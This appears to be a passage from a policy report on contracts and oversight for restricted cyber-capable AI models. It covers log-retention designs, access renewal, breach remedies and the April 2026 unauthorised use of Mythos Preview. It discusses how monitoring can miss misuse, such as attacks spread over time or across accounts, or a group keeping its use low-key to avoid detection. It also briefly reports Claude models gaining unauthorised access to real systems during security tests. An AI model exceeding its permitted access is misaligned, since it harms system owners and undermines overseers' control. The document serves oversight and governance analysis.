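4. The customer's security team reads the transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but it cannot open the transcripts.

The name "zero data retention" is slightly misleading here, since the customer still keeps everything for a month. It means only that Anthropic doesn't.

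Suppose a thief takes over a tester's account at the power company and uses it to attack hospitals. A scan might detect the pattern even if each request looked normal. The company's security team would see that no colleague had written the prompts and could shut down the account. Anthropic would know the kind of harm suspected, but it would learn which hospitals were in danger only if the company told it.

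This works well when the participant is a victim, but much less well when it is responsible for the attacks. If a manager had approved them, the company that carried out the attacks would also hold the transcripts. Anthropic could still question the company or restrict its access, but it would have no transcripts to check the company's answers against.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) raised further problems when Anthropic announced the system. Anthropic had not said how long a period each scan would cover, so outsiders couldn't judge what an attacker might hide by spreading requests over time. Anthropic had also argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection needs 30 days. Customers also have to staff the alert queue. The large banks that helped design the system have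 people on duty for this, but a small company might leave an alert unread for a week.

Customers also lose some features while the system is on. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once for later processing, and does not run its hosted agents. A security team that scans large amounts of code overnight may have to reorganise its work. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud host for the storage.

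### Four ways to monitor use

Developers could also rely on an independent auditor or on periodic attestations, in which the participant formally states at intervals that it has used the model only as agreed. The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who holds the records | Who can read them | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-held logs | The developer or its cloud host | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag | Misuse spread over more than the retention period |
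| Customer-held logs with automated checks | The participant | Automated systems and the participant's own staff | Misuse that the participant condones, attacks spread across several participants, alerts that nobody answers |
| Independent auditor | The participant, with the auditor reading them on site | The auditor and the participant's own staff | Misuse outside the auditor's sample or between visits |
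| Periodic attestation | The participant, if it keeps any | The participant's own staff | Stolen accounts, dishonest employees, false statements |

Scans of customer-held logs may miss an attack across several participants because each scan covers only one customer's storage. If a thief uses stolen accounts at five companies, the developer has to connect five alerts that contain very little detail. If the developer held the logs itself, it could compare the requests directly.

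An auditor could resolve disputes that automated alerts leave open. If the software flags an attack on a hospital and the testing firm replies that the hospital agreed to it, the auditor could compare the transcripts with the hospital's authorisation letter and tell the developer only whether they match. Anthropic's cyber programme rules do not provide for such an auditor. The company has, though, planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

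The main drawback of using an auditor is that one more organisation sees participants' confidential data. Companies told Anthropic that adding a trusted data vendor means notifying all their customers and updating contracts, and an auditor who reads client data could create the same work. Calling in an auditor only when an alert remains unresolved would limit both the exposure and the cost.

Attestation exposes the least data, though it also detects the least misuse. Anthropic already requires attestations at admission, but they cover security controls such as login methods, not how the participant later uses the model. Requiring regular statements about use would make a manager check that every test had permission, but it would not reveal a thief the manager doesn't know about. Such statements are therefore too weak to be the only check on a team that develops exploits.

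For such a team, customer-held logs with a right to send in an auditor seem the best combination, if the participant can answer alerts promptly. A participant without security staff on duty may be safer with developer-held logs, because the developer can then watch for a stolen account.

### What the contract should say

Each design needs different terms:

| Clause | Developer-held logs | Customer-held logs | Independent auditor | Periodic attestation |
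|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Safety checks only | Scans only for listed kinds of misuse | Only the question in dispute | Only to judge continued access |
| Access by staff | Approved reviewers, after a flag | No developer staff; named participant staff | Named auditors who take no copies | No developer access to prompts |
| Deletion date | A fixed day, with a maximum for flagged records | A minimum period, longer for open cases | Notes destroyed after the report | Supporting records kept until the next statement |
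| No training | Covers models and filters | Also covers temporary copies | Binds the auditor too | Covers any evidence supplied |
| Breach notice | Developer tells the participant | Each tells the other | Auditor tells both | Participant tells the developer |
| Audit rights | Participant may inspect the access log | Auditor may read flagged transcripts | Participant may contest the findings | Developer may ask for proof |

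The contract should state exactly what the developer may use retained data for. Anthropic said it would use retained data only for safety, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*. But "safety" could include training better filters on participants' prompts. Help Net Security reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data is not used to train models or filters. A participant whose logs stay with Anthropic should ask for the same promise in writing.

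Deletion terms can conflict too. Anthropic says it keeps no copies once data reaches the customer's storage, but in its general documentation it reserves the right to retain flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero data retention. The contract should specify which rule prevails.

For breach notices, Anthropic refers customers to their own agreements and its data processing addendum. Such addenda usually deal with personal data. An exploit for the hospital's server may contain no personal data, but the hospital would need to know within hours if somebody stole it. The notice clause should therefore cover all prompts and answers.

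Participants and developers should both have audit rights. A participant needs to see who has opened its records, and a developer needs a way to test the participant's explanation of an alert. Under OpenAI's system, the customer chooses whether to share the relevant content. A contract could keep that choice for ordinary alerts but require an auditor's review for serious ones, and set out the consequences for refusal separately.

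### Does keeping records catch misuse?

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic says that it has seen substantial attempted misuse, some through stolen business accounts, and that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Its September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This is good evidence that attackers work across sessions, but Help Net Security's account of the case doesn't establish that stored prompts exposed the operation, or that checks on single requests would have missed it.

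OpenAI's position gives Anthropic's argument some support. OpenAI was competing for customers who disliked the 30-day rule, yet it agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. But both companies were promoting their own monitoring systems when they made the argument, and neither said in its announcement how many cases it had caught using longer records.

No independent group appears to have published such a count either. An outside laboratory could produce one by staging attacks and running the same detection software on single requests, then on a week of records, then on a month of records. It would need to count both the attacks the software caught and the authorised tests it wrongly flagged. Staged attacks would also keep participants' real prompts out of the experiment.

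## When should access end, and how is it renewed?

A participant's access should end on a fixed date unless the developer renews it, and someone should confirm the list of individual users more often than that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public cyber rules currently give no general end date or renewal procedure, so an approved participant keeps its access until some event ends it.

An admission check describes an organisation only as it was on the day of the check. A testing firm that passed in May may have a new owner and many new testers by the following spring. An expiry clause ends access on a set date or after a specified event unless the developer renews it. This gives both sides a reason for re-verification, a check that the participant still meets the conditions of admission.

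### What can expire

Access depends on several things that can end at different times:

| What ends | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's grant | Nobody covered by the approval can use the restricted access | An individual drops the paid plan that OpenAI requires |
| A user's permission | One person loses access and colleagues keep it | An administrator removes a tester who has left |
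| An access key | Software that uses the key stops working until it gets a new one | Anthropic's seven-day limit for Defense Access |
| Credits | Access continues at the normal price | OpenAI's credits for Amazon customers, which expire on 31 March 2027 |
| Confidentiality | The participant may discuss what it found | Anthropic's change to the Glasswing terms in May |
| The whole arrangement | All participants lose access or move to another programme | Glasswing's members moving into the Cyber Verification Program in October |

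Confidentiality and access need not end together. Partners were still using Mythos when Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported the May change that let them share findings. Deleting a departing tester's key may not be enough to end access. If the administrator forgets to remove the tester's permission as well, the tester may be able to create another key.

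Expiry terms come in three types. A fixed-date term ends access on a stated day, such as 12 months after approval. Both sides can plan for it, but it doesn't end access early if a problem appears in the second month.

An event-based term ends access when a specified event happens, such as the participant changing owners or turning off a required security control. It can end access much sooner than a fixed date would if somebody notices the event, but often only the participant knows about it.

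An open-ended term runs until one side ends it. This avoids needless interruptions, but nobody has to check whether the reasons for approval still hold.

A contract can combine a fixed date with a short list of events that trigger an earlier check. This combination seems best for a team that develops exploits.

### What the published terms provide

The August 2026 version of OpenAI's participant addendum for Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) has no end date or renewal procedure for access. It mentions "the term in which TAC is used" but doesn't specify how long that term is. OpenAI may require more documents or assurances before it lets access continue, so it can re-verify participants at any time. Participants can't know when a request will come or how long they will have to answer it.

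Individuals face more specific conditions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said that individual accounts would need hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login, from 1 September. OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October. Individual users must also keep an eligible paid plan and leave Advanced Account Security turned on. A user who fails to meet any of these conditions can lose access, and fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore it. If the security setup was the cause, the user must verify their identity again, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

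A participant can also lose access to a model while it is still approved. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the connection that customers' software uses, on 1 February 2027. All organisations approved for Daybreak Red can use GPT-5.6-Cyber instead, but they need a separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic gives no end date or renewal rule for any tier in the public rules of its Cyber Verification Program. The approval email Anthropic sent to the Fintable applicant in September had no end date either. Participants can download the programme terms they accepted from the application portal, and should check them for any end or renewal date.

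Anthropic's tiers also cover future models, so an approval based on the risks of Mythos 5.1 can carry over to a much stronger successor. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is more cautious, because a stronger model prompts a new decision.

Anthropic enforces some limits automatically. If a Console customer exceeds the user limit for one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until the customer is back within the limit. If the power company had already filled its Specialized seats, appointing one more administrator from another department would cut off the whole team.

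Either side may also end the main contract for any reason, according to ConductAtlas' *Termination for Convenience and Immediate Termination*, a summary of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice unless it believes the law prohibits the service. The public programme rules set no such notice period for withdrawing only the restricted access. Anthropic also offers preview products "on a temporary basis", so users know that access will end but not when.

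Google Cloud's Advanced AI Safety Addendum stays in force for as long as the customer's project exists, though the customer may stop using the models at any time. An open-ended term is reasonable because the addendum mainly lets Google store and review prompts, which it needs to do for as long as the customer uses the models. Such a term wouldn't be a sufficient basis for deciding whether a red team should keep its permissions.

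### Keys that last a week

Anthropic's strictest time limits are on access keys. Until 15 December 2026, a Defense Access workspace accepts only keys that expire within seven days. After that date, Anthropic says in one part of its rules that it will bar "static or long-lived" keys, but in the set-up instructions it says it won't allow API keys at all. The same instructions already require Red Team and Specialized customers to turn keys off, although the list of controls for those tiers mentions replacing them every seven days. Given these inconsistencies, participants should plan to work without API keys.

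Anthropic recommends replacing permanent keys with Workload Identity Federation. The participant's software proves its identity through a system the participant already uses, such as its cloud account, and receives a temporary credential. This leaves no permanent key in a file for a thief to copy.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, but they don't show whether the holder should still have access. If a tester moves to the accounts department and keeps the old permission, the system can keep issuing them new credentials for years.

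### When re-verification fails

Re-verification can also shut out people who did nothing wrong. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user described losing access on 7 July because a paid plan had lapsed. The user bought an eligible plan and resubmitted the same identity documents, but kept getting prompts to try again. Support staff said they couldn't override the result. Several others described similar trouble, and some switched to Claude.

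In August, some users lost access because of OpenAI's own error. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had been approved for more than a month, lost access through a technical fault, and then failed the new check. OpenAI's help page describes what appears to be the same problem. The company corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. It asked those users to reapply under the current requirements, again without guaranteeing approval.

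People who regain access easily have little reason to post, so these threads don't show how common the failures are. One user wanted access to prepare for an exam, which is less urgent than defending a hospital. But OpenAI's instructions confirm the most worrying part of the complaints, that support staff can't change a verification decision.

How much a participant loses when access ends depends on the tier. In an internal test, OpenAI gave its models advanced requests such as building exploit chains (several exploits used in sequence) and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access and 1.5% with the public safeguards. A red team that dropped from Red to Blue halfway through a test would lose nearly all of the model's help with this work. The figures don't cover ordinary defensive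 tasks, where losing Blue access may matter more.

### How long does a head start last?

There is less reason to restrict a capability once attackers can get it elsewhere. If a thief can download a model that writes an exploit for a hospital's records server, refusing the same help to an unverified tester does little to protect the hospital and still slows the tester down.

Anthropic warned in June that other companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse once they matched Mythos. It estimated that many would catch up in 6 to 12 months, which means between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027, so it is too early to judge the estimate as a whole.

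At least one competitor was close much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made unusually large advances in cyber capability in April. But OpenAI also requires checks before giving access to its strongest cyber capabilities. A rival that restricts its own model helps attackers much less than one that releases an equivalent for anyone to download.

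In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far such downloadable, or open-weight, models lag behind. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from work for someone with a general technical background to expert work, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

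AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In June, AISI official Andrew Strait had suggested 5 to 7 months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

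If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. AISI warned against such predictions because its comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The July results also don't cover Kimi K3, which AISI planned to test after that model's release, so they can't settle whether an open-weight model had caught up by the autumn.

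*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a lead of 4 to 7 months can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so their lead may have been larger.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the absolute results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-run company. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune its set-up for them. Price is unlikely to deter attackers, since AISI put the cost of a long attack run at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

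The restricted models also keep improving. On a test called CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic reports scores of 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5, which the public can buy with safeguards on, scored 81.3% with them off. By this measure, Opus 5.5 had more underlying ability than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of September, and only safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

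It therefore makes more sense to review the restricted tasks every six months or so, which is within AISI's estimated lag, than to end the whole arrangement after a year on the assumption that everyone else has caught up. The newest model may still be well ahead. If open-weight models can already do a task reliably, the developer should consider moving it to a lower tier or allowing it for everyone. The developer can keep tighter checks on the tasks that only the newest models can do.

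### Yearly renewal for genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has long experience renewing qualified researchers' access to human genetic data that it can't publish openly. A principal investigator and their institution request access from an NIH committee, which reviews and approves requests (Federal Register, 2026).

Under the NIH Data Use Certification Agreement, access lasts one year. Before the year ends, the researcher must submit either a renewal or a close-out, along with an annual progress update. FaceBase, a data repository with similar terms, defines the update as a summary of the research that lists any resulting talks and publications. In a close-out, the researcher ends the project and confirms that they have destroyed the data.

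NIH gives people who develop tools and services around the data two years of access. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* requires their renewal request to describe briefly how access contributed to the work, affirm that the lead developer and supervised staff followed the terms, and report any misuse or breach.

These rules may change. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) collects responses to a draft policy on controlled data, which was open for comment until 18 March. A company that wants to borrow the wording should first check which version applies.

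AI developers could require participants to either renew their access or close it out. Participants would have to report on their access either way, and a forgotten project wouldn't stay open indefinitely. The report is short enough for a busy team to write.

A yearly renewal date for cyber defence access needs an emergency extension. A geneticist can usually wait a week for a late approval, but a hospital whose servers are under attack can't. Access also needs an earlier check when a much stronger model arrives, because a developer may replace its model several times in a year, while a genetic dataset stays much the same.

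NIH estimates that outside users spend 9,784 hours a year on its data-sharing forms and systems, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Refines Genomic Data Sharing Online Tools*. That equals roughly five full-time jobs, but it includes time spent submitting data as well as requesting it, so it doesn't show how long one renewal takes.

### A renewal procedure

Suppose the power company receives Red Team Access for 12 months. A workable renewal could run as follows:

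1. **Notice.** The developer writes to two named contacts 90 days before the end date, in case one of them has left. It lists what it needs and when.
2. **Fresh evidence.** Within 30 days, the company confirms its legal name, owner, team lead and current users. It replaces any certificate that has expired, but doesn't resend evidence that is still valid.
3. **Review of use.** The developer looks at past alerts and how the company answered them. It asks to see a few signed test authorisations, with confidential details removed, and checks whether the team still needs this tier.
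4. **Decision.** At least 30 days before the end date, the developer renews the access, narrows it or refuses, and gives its reasons.
5. **Appeal.** The company has 14 days to object. Someone who did not make the first decision reviews the case and has the power to correct a mistake.
6. **Lapse by default.** If the company ignores the notice and two reminders, its access ends on the stated date.

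The last step should apply only when the participant fails to act. If the participant has sent everything on time and the developer is behind, access should continue until the developer decides. This matters because Anthropic already takes longer than its two-week target to review Red Team applications. During a backlog, the developer can still suspend access at once if it has evidence of misuse or a stolen account.

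Access should also continue during an appeal unless there is such evidence. If the company is dealing with an active attack when its access is due to end, a single 14-day extension would let it finish the urgent work.

The developer should bring the check forward if the company is sold, the team lead changes or the team takes on a different kind of security work, since each can undermine the original approval. An early check can be limited to whatever has changed. A new team lead, for example, shouldn't require a fresh search of the company registry.

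### How often should someone check the users?

An arrangement with 200 participants, about the size of Glasswing in June, would have 15,000 permissions if each participant had 75 users, the Red Team limit. If 20% of users left their employers each year and nobody removed their permissions, about 3,000 permissions would belong to people who had left after a year. A check every 90 days that removed every leaver would keep that number to about 740 at most (15,000 × 20% × 90/365).

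The average number of stale permissions matters too, because one can be misused on any day. If people leave at a steady rate, about 1,500 permissions are stale on a typical day under yearly checks, compared with about 370 under 90-day checks.

The figure of 3,000 is a worst case. A leaver can't use a stale permission if the employer has closed their login, and a team at its limit has to free a seat before it can add a replacement. But if one leaver in 20 kept a working login, about 150 former employees could still reach the model after a year, compared with 37 after 90 days.

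Checking names takes little time. If a manager needs two minutes to confirm each user, one round takes each participant 2.5 hours, and four rounds a year take 10 hours. Across the arrangement, the total is 500 hours per round and 2,000 hours a year.

A full renewal takes much more work, and a mistake in one can cut off a whole team's access. Suppose 2% of renewals fail by mistake and each takes 10 working days to fix. With yearly renewals, four participants and their 300 users would lose access during the year, for a total of 3,000 working days across all users. Quarterly renewals would raise that to 12,000. Users could still do other work while they waited, but every extra renewal would add to the days of lost access.

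It is therefore better for participants to confirm their users every 90 days and for the developer to renew the organisation's access once a year. If a manager doesn't confirm a user, only that user should lose access. The contract should also require participants to remove leavers within one working day, with the 90-day check as a backup for any they miss. Single sign-on, which Anthropic requires for Specialized Access, makes prompt removal easier because closing one company login can shut off several services.

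### Duties that continue after access ends

Ending access prevents new requests, but the participant keeps whatever the model has already produced. Suppose the testing firm leaves a programme in March with the records-server exploit still in its archive. In May, it learns that a former tester took a copy. The developer and the hospital need to know, even though the firm is no longer a participant.

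A survival clause lists the duties that continue after a contract ends. OpenAI's addendum doesn't contain one, although the main contract may. A specific clause for restricted access could work like this:

| Duty | When it should end |
|---|---|
| Keep working exploits secure and don't sell or share them | When the participant has destroyed them |
| Report misuse that happened during the access period | Two years after access ends |
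| Finish coordinated disclosure of flaws already found | When the software's maker has fixed the flaw, or the disclosure period has run out |
| Keep a client's network details secret | When the client agrees to release them |
| Preserve records for an open investigation | When the investigation closes |
| Protect prompts the developer has stored | When the developer has deleted them |

Anthropic says it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, so with the two-year limit the developer could still compare a late report with its own records. Responsibility for losses caused during the access period should also continue, within the limits the contract sets for breaches.

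Other duties should end when access ends. A former participant has no reason to keep updating its intake form or running background checks for the programme. A general secrecy term also should not stop it from warning others about a flaw that is still dangerous.

The firm could confirm in a close-out statement that it has removed all users, turned off its credentials and destroyed any exploits it no longer needs. If the hospital still needs an exploit to test its repair, the firm can say in the statement who will keep it and until when. The developer can check on its own system that the credentials no longer work, but it has to rely on the firm's statement that no other copies of the exploits remain.

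## What happens when a participant breaks the terms?

A developer that suspects a breach can cut a participant off at once, without going to court. Recovering money is slower and usually takes a lawsuit, unless the participant agrees to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep wide discretion over access, and their published programme rules don't promise a participant notice, reasons or an appeal. Clauses aimed at participants also don't bind the developer's own contractors. In April 2026, outsiders used Mythos Preview for at least two weeks, reportedly with help from a contractor who worked for Anthropic.

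### From a blocked request to a court order

The table lists the possible remedies, from mildest to most severe:

| Remedy | What it does | Who decides | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | Stops one answer | The developer's filters | Seconds |
| Revoked key | Disconnects whoever uses that key | The developer or the participant | Minutes |
| Narrower tier | Blocks some work that the participant could do before | The developer | The same day |
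| Suspension | Stops all restricted access for a time | The developer | The same day |
| Termination | Ends the restricted access, and sometimes the main contract too | The developer | The same day, or after any notice the contract requires |
| Damages claim | Makes the participant pay for the developer's own losses | A court or arbitrator, unless the two sides settle | Months or years |
| Indemnity | Makes the participant pay what the developer owes to somebody else | The participant, or a court if it refuses | After a third party makes a claim, often months or years |
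| Court order | Forbids named people to do something, or makes them hand over material | A court | Days in an emergency, otherwise months |

The developer can apply every remedy up to and including termination through its own systems, so it can act first and leave the participant to object later. It doesn't have to start with the mildest remedy.

Suppose one of the testing firm's employees uses the records-server exploit against a second hospital, which never agreed to a test. Revoking the employee's key stops new requests, but the exploit is still on the employee's laptop. The firm can demand the exploit back, but only a court can compel the employee to return it. The second hospital will also want compensation, which changing the firm's access can't provide.

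### What OpenAI and Anthropic can do

OpenAI's participant addendum lets it take any action it considers necessary to protect "the safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business". The addendum lists suspension or termination without a refund, demands for more documents, new conditions on use, and legal action. OpenAI has sole discretion and doesn't have to show that the participant broke a term. Protecting its business is also a much broader ground than preventing cyberattacks. Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI drop a participant whose lawful work embarrassed the company.

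American courts commonly read a duty of good faith into contracts, which might help a participant that lost access for a dishonest reason. But courts differ on how far that duty limits a power the contract leaves to one side's sole discretion, so a participant shouldn't rely on it.

A false or outdated answer on the intake form is a material breach of both the addendum and "the Agreement", presumably the main contract. A material breach is serious enough to justify ending a contract, so a company that forgot to report a change could put its ordinary OpenAI services at risk, along with any customer product that runs on them.

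Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Requiring a violation limits its discretion, although Anthropic judges for itself whether one has occurred. It also doesn't specify whose activity counts, so if a thief took over an account at the power company, Anthropic could apparently withdraw the company's access. That makes sense as an emergency measure but would be harsh if it were permanent.

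Anthropic's automatic measures at least make it clear how to regain access. A Console customer that loses access to the programme by exceeding its user limit can regain it by removing the surplus users, and nobody has to judge its motives. The rule is still harsher than it needs to be, because one surplus user stops everyone's work when blocking only the newest user would enforce the same limit.

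The public rules don't explain how a participant can return after Anthropic decides to withdraw its access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but it is unclear whether removed participants can too. Neither company commits in these documents to announcing removals, so outsiders can't use them to judge how often either company exercises these powers. Losing access doesn't prove that a participant broke the terms. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access because of a US export order.

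### Who pays for the damage?

OpenAI's addendum requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI if any use of the approved credentials violates the addendum. This means the customer must cover any resulting amounts payable to a third party. The customer must also defend OpenAI, which normally means paying for its lawyers. OpenAI exempts government bodies that the law prohibits from giving an indemnity.

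Suppose the second hospital has to shut down its records system for three days and sues both the testing firm and OpenAI. If a court orders OpenAI to pay $1 million and OpenAI spends another $500,000 on its defence, the firm owes OpenAI $1.5 million. The firm must also pay whatever it owes the hospital directly.

Business contracts often cap a customer's liability at about what it paid over the previous year. If the firm pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and its main contract has such a cap, it would ordinarily owe no more than $60,000. But OpenAI's addendum removes the limits on the customer's liability, so in this example the firm owes $1.5 million.

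The firm's liability is uncapped under the whole addendum, so OpenAI could also claim for its own losses from a false form answer or a late report of a stolen key, though it would still have to prove them. Any limits on OpenAI's liability in the main contract remain.

The indemnity also seems to cover conduct that the customer never approved. A thief who carries out an attack with a stolen key is using the approved credentials in violation of the addendum, so the customer may have to pay even if its security was good. OpenAI can fairly argue that the customer is better placed to protect its own keys. But unlimited liability could bankrupt a small testing firm, and OpenAI would then recover little of what it was owed.

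A fairer clause would cover misuse that the customer approved or could have prevented with reasonable care, up to an amount the customer can insure. Participants should check their insurance before they sign, because liability policies often exclude obligations that a company takes on by contract. The public rules of Anthropic's cyber programme don't mention an indemnity, but participants should look for one in the programme terms and their main contract.

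### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

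The group reportedly had help from an Anthropic contractor with legitimate access and used information from an earlier leak at another company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models too. It did harmless things with Mythos, such as building simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice and shut it out. This account relies on an anonymous source and on what the group chose to show, so outsiders can't confirm that the use was harmless.

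On 22 April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had found no sign that the breach extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. In its statement, Anthropic didn't confirm who the users were, how long they had access or what they did.

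The group had access for at least 14 days, from 7 to 21 April. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access, but the article was relaying Bloomberg's report, so it doesn't show that Anthropic left the access open until then. The press reports from that week give no end date.

Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic was still investigating on 22 April and that the full extent of the access was unclear. The Reserve Bank of Australia was discussing the risks to the financial system with other regulators. At the time, Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense over the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The Next Web pointed out that the incident weakened Anthropic's argument that it rigorously controls access to its models.

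David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". He said thousands of people across Glasswing's companies probably had access, and each additional person raised the risk. Even if each of 2,000 users had only an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking access during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. But this leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so a smaller Glasswing might not have prevented it. Lindner also claimed that China must already have breached the model, which doesn't follow from this case.

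### Which clauses would have helped?

CBS News reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. The most important contract in this case was therefore Anthropic's agreement with its vendor. The terms for Glasswing's members would have mattered only if the vendor was also a member, which the reports don't suggest. Developers should hold their suppliers to rules at least as strict as those for participants.

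A ban on sharing credentials would have made the contractor's reported conduct a breach, but it can't stop someone who is willing to break it. A better clause would restrict the vendor's accounts to the models its staff needed for their work, because software can enforce that limit. Tying each login to a named person and an approved device would also have made access harder to share.

Filters that look for cyberattacks would probably have missed the group, since a request for a simple website looks innocent. Anthropic could have learned more by comparing the people and devices that used the model with those it had approved. It would need to make this comparison daily, because a review every 90 days could easily miss access that lasted two weeks.

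A duty to report suspected misuse wouldn't have helped if the only person at the vendor who knew about the misuse was the one who had helped the group. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it first heard of the access from journalists.

Once Anthropic knew of the breach, it needed the power to revoke the vendor's credentials, freeze the affected environment and read its logs. The vendor's contract should therefore require the vendor to preserve records and cooperate with an investigation. An indemnity limited to third-party claims would have paid nothing unless somebody outside Anthropic claimed a loss, and the reports don't mention any such claim. To win damages, Anthropic would have had to put a monetary value on the harm to its reputation. The vendor's contract presumably didn't bind the forum's other members, so Anthropic would probably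 have had to pursue them under laws against unauthorised computer access.

Anthropic responded to a later failure by pausing external cybersecurity testing. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment. The pause lasted about a month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. When testing resumed, evaluators had to use sealed test environments, stress-test them and monitor the models continuously.

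This is a good example of how to handle a suspension, because the conditions for resuming addressed what had gone wrong. But a month's suspension, which was acceptable for evaluators testing the models for safety, is too long for a hospital that depends on the model during an attack.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

A developer can usually withdraw access without going to court, so a participant that disagrees has to bring the case. The developer needs an enforceable contract if it wants to recover money or stop someone from using what the model has already produced.

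The terms of a restricted programme are easier to enforce than those at the bottom of a website. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce website terms because the user never clearly accepted them. A participant in OpenAI's programme would struggle to argue this, because the participant's representative certifies that they have authority to sign and that the company accepts the terms.

The developer may struggle to prove the breach and its own loss. If the participant keeps the logs, the developer may need a court to order their disclosure. Most of the loss may also fall on others. If an exploit shuts down a hospital, for example, the developer's only expense may be its investigation. A contract could set in advance the sum owed for each breach, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

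Copyright gives developers little extra protection. American copyright law requires a human author, so it may not protect an exploit written entirely by a model. If it doesn't, the developer can't use copyright to stop a stranger from copying the exploit and has to rely on its contract, which the stranger hasn't signed.

Some American courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that only recreate the control over copying that copyright law provides. They might reject a ban on sharing the model's output for that reason. They are much less likely to reject a ban on attacking a hospital's computers without permission, because it restricts what someone does to another organisation's systems.

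A court order is most useful when money can't undo the harm, as when a former tester is about to publish a working exploit. A judge can issue a temporary order within days. But the order generally binds only the people it names and those who knowingly help them, and members of an anonymous forum may be hard to identify.

Enforcement is also harder across borders, because a developer that wins in California may need a second court to collect money abroad. The governing law matters too. Under German law, for example, courts can strike down unreasonable standard terms even between businesses, which could affect an unlimited liability clause.

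### Speed against fairness

Wide discretion is most valuable when a thief may be using an account, because every hour of delay gives the thief more time. The same discretion can hurt an honest participant whose defences rely on the model. A rough calculation shows when immediate suspension is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is correct, *H* the harm that suspension would prevent if it is correct, and *C* the cost of suspending an honest participant. Suspension is the better choice when:

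*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If leaving a thief connected would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly suspending the participant, the developer should act on a suspicion that is only about 5% likely to be right (1/21). If the participant is fighting off an attack, losing the model could do as much harm as leaving the thief connected. The developer should then suspend the whole team only if the suspicion is more likely right than wrong.

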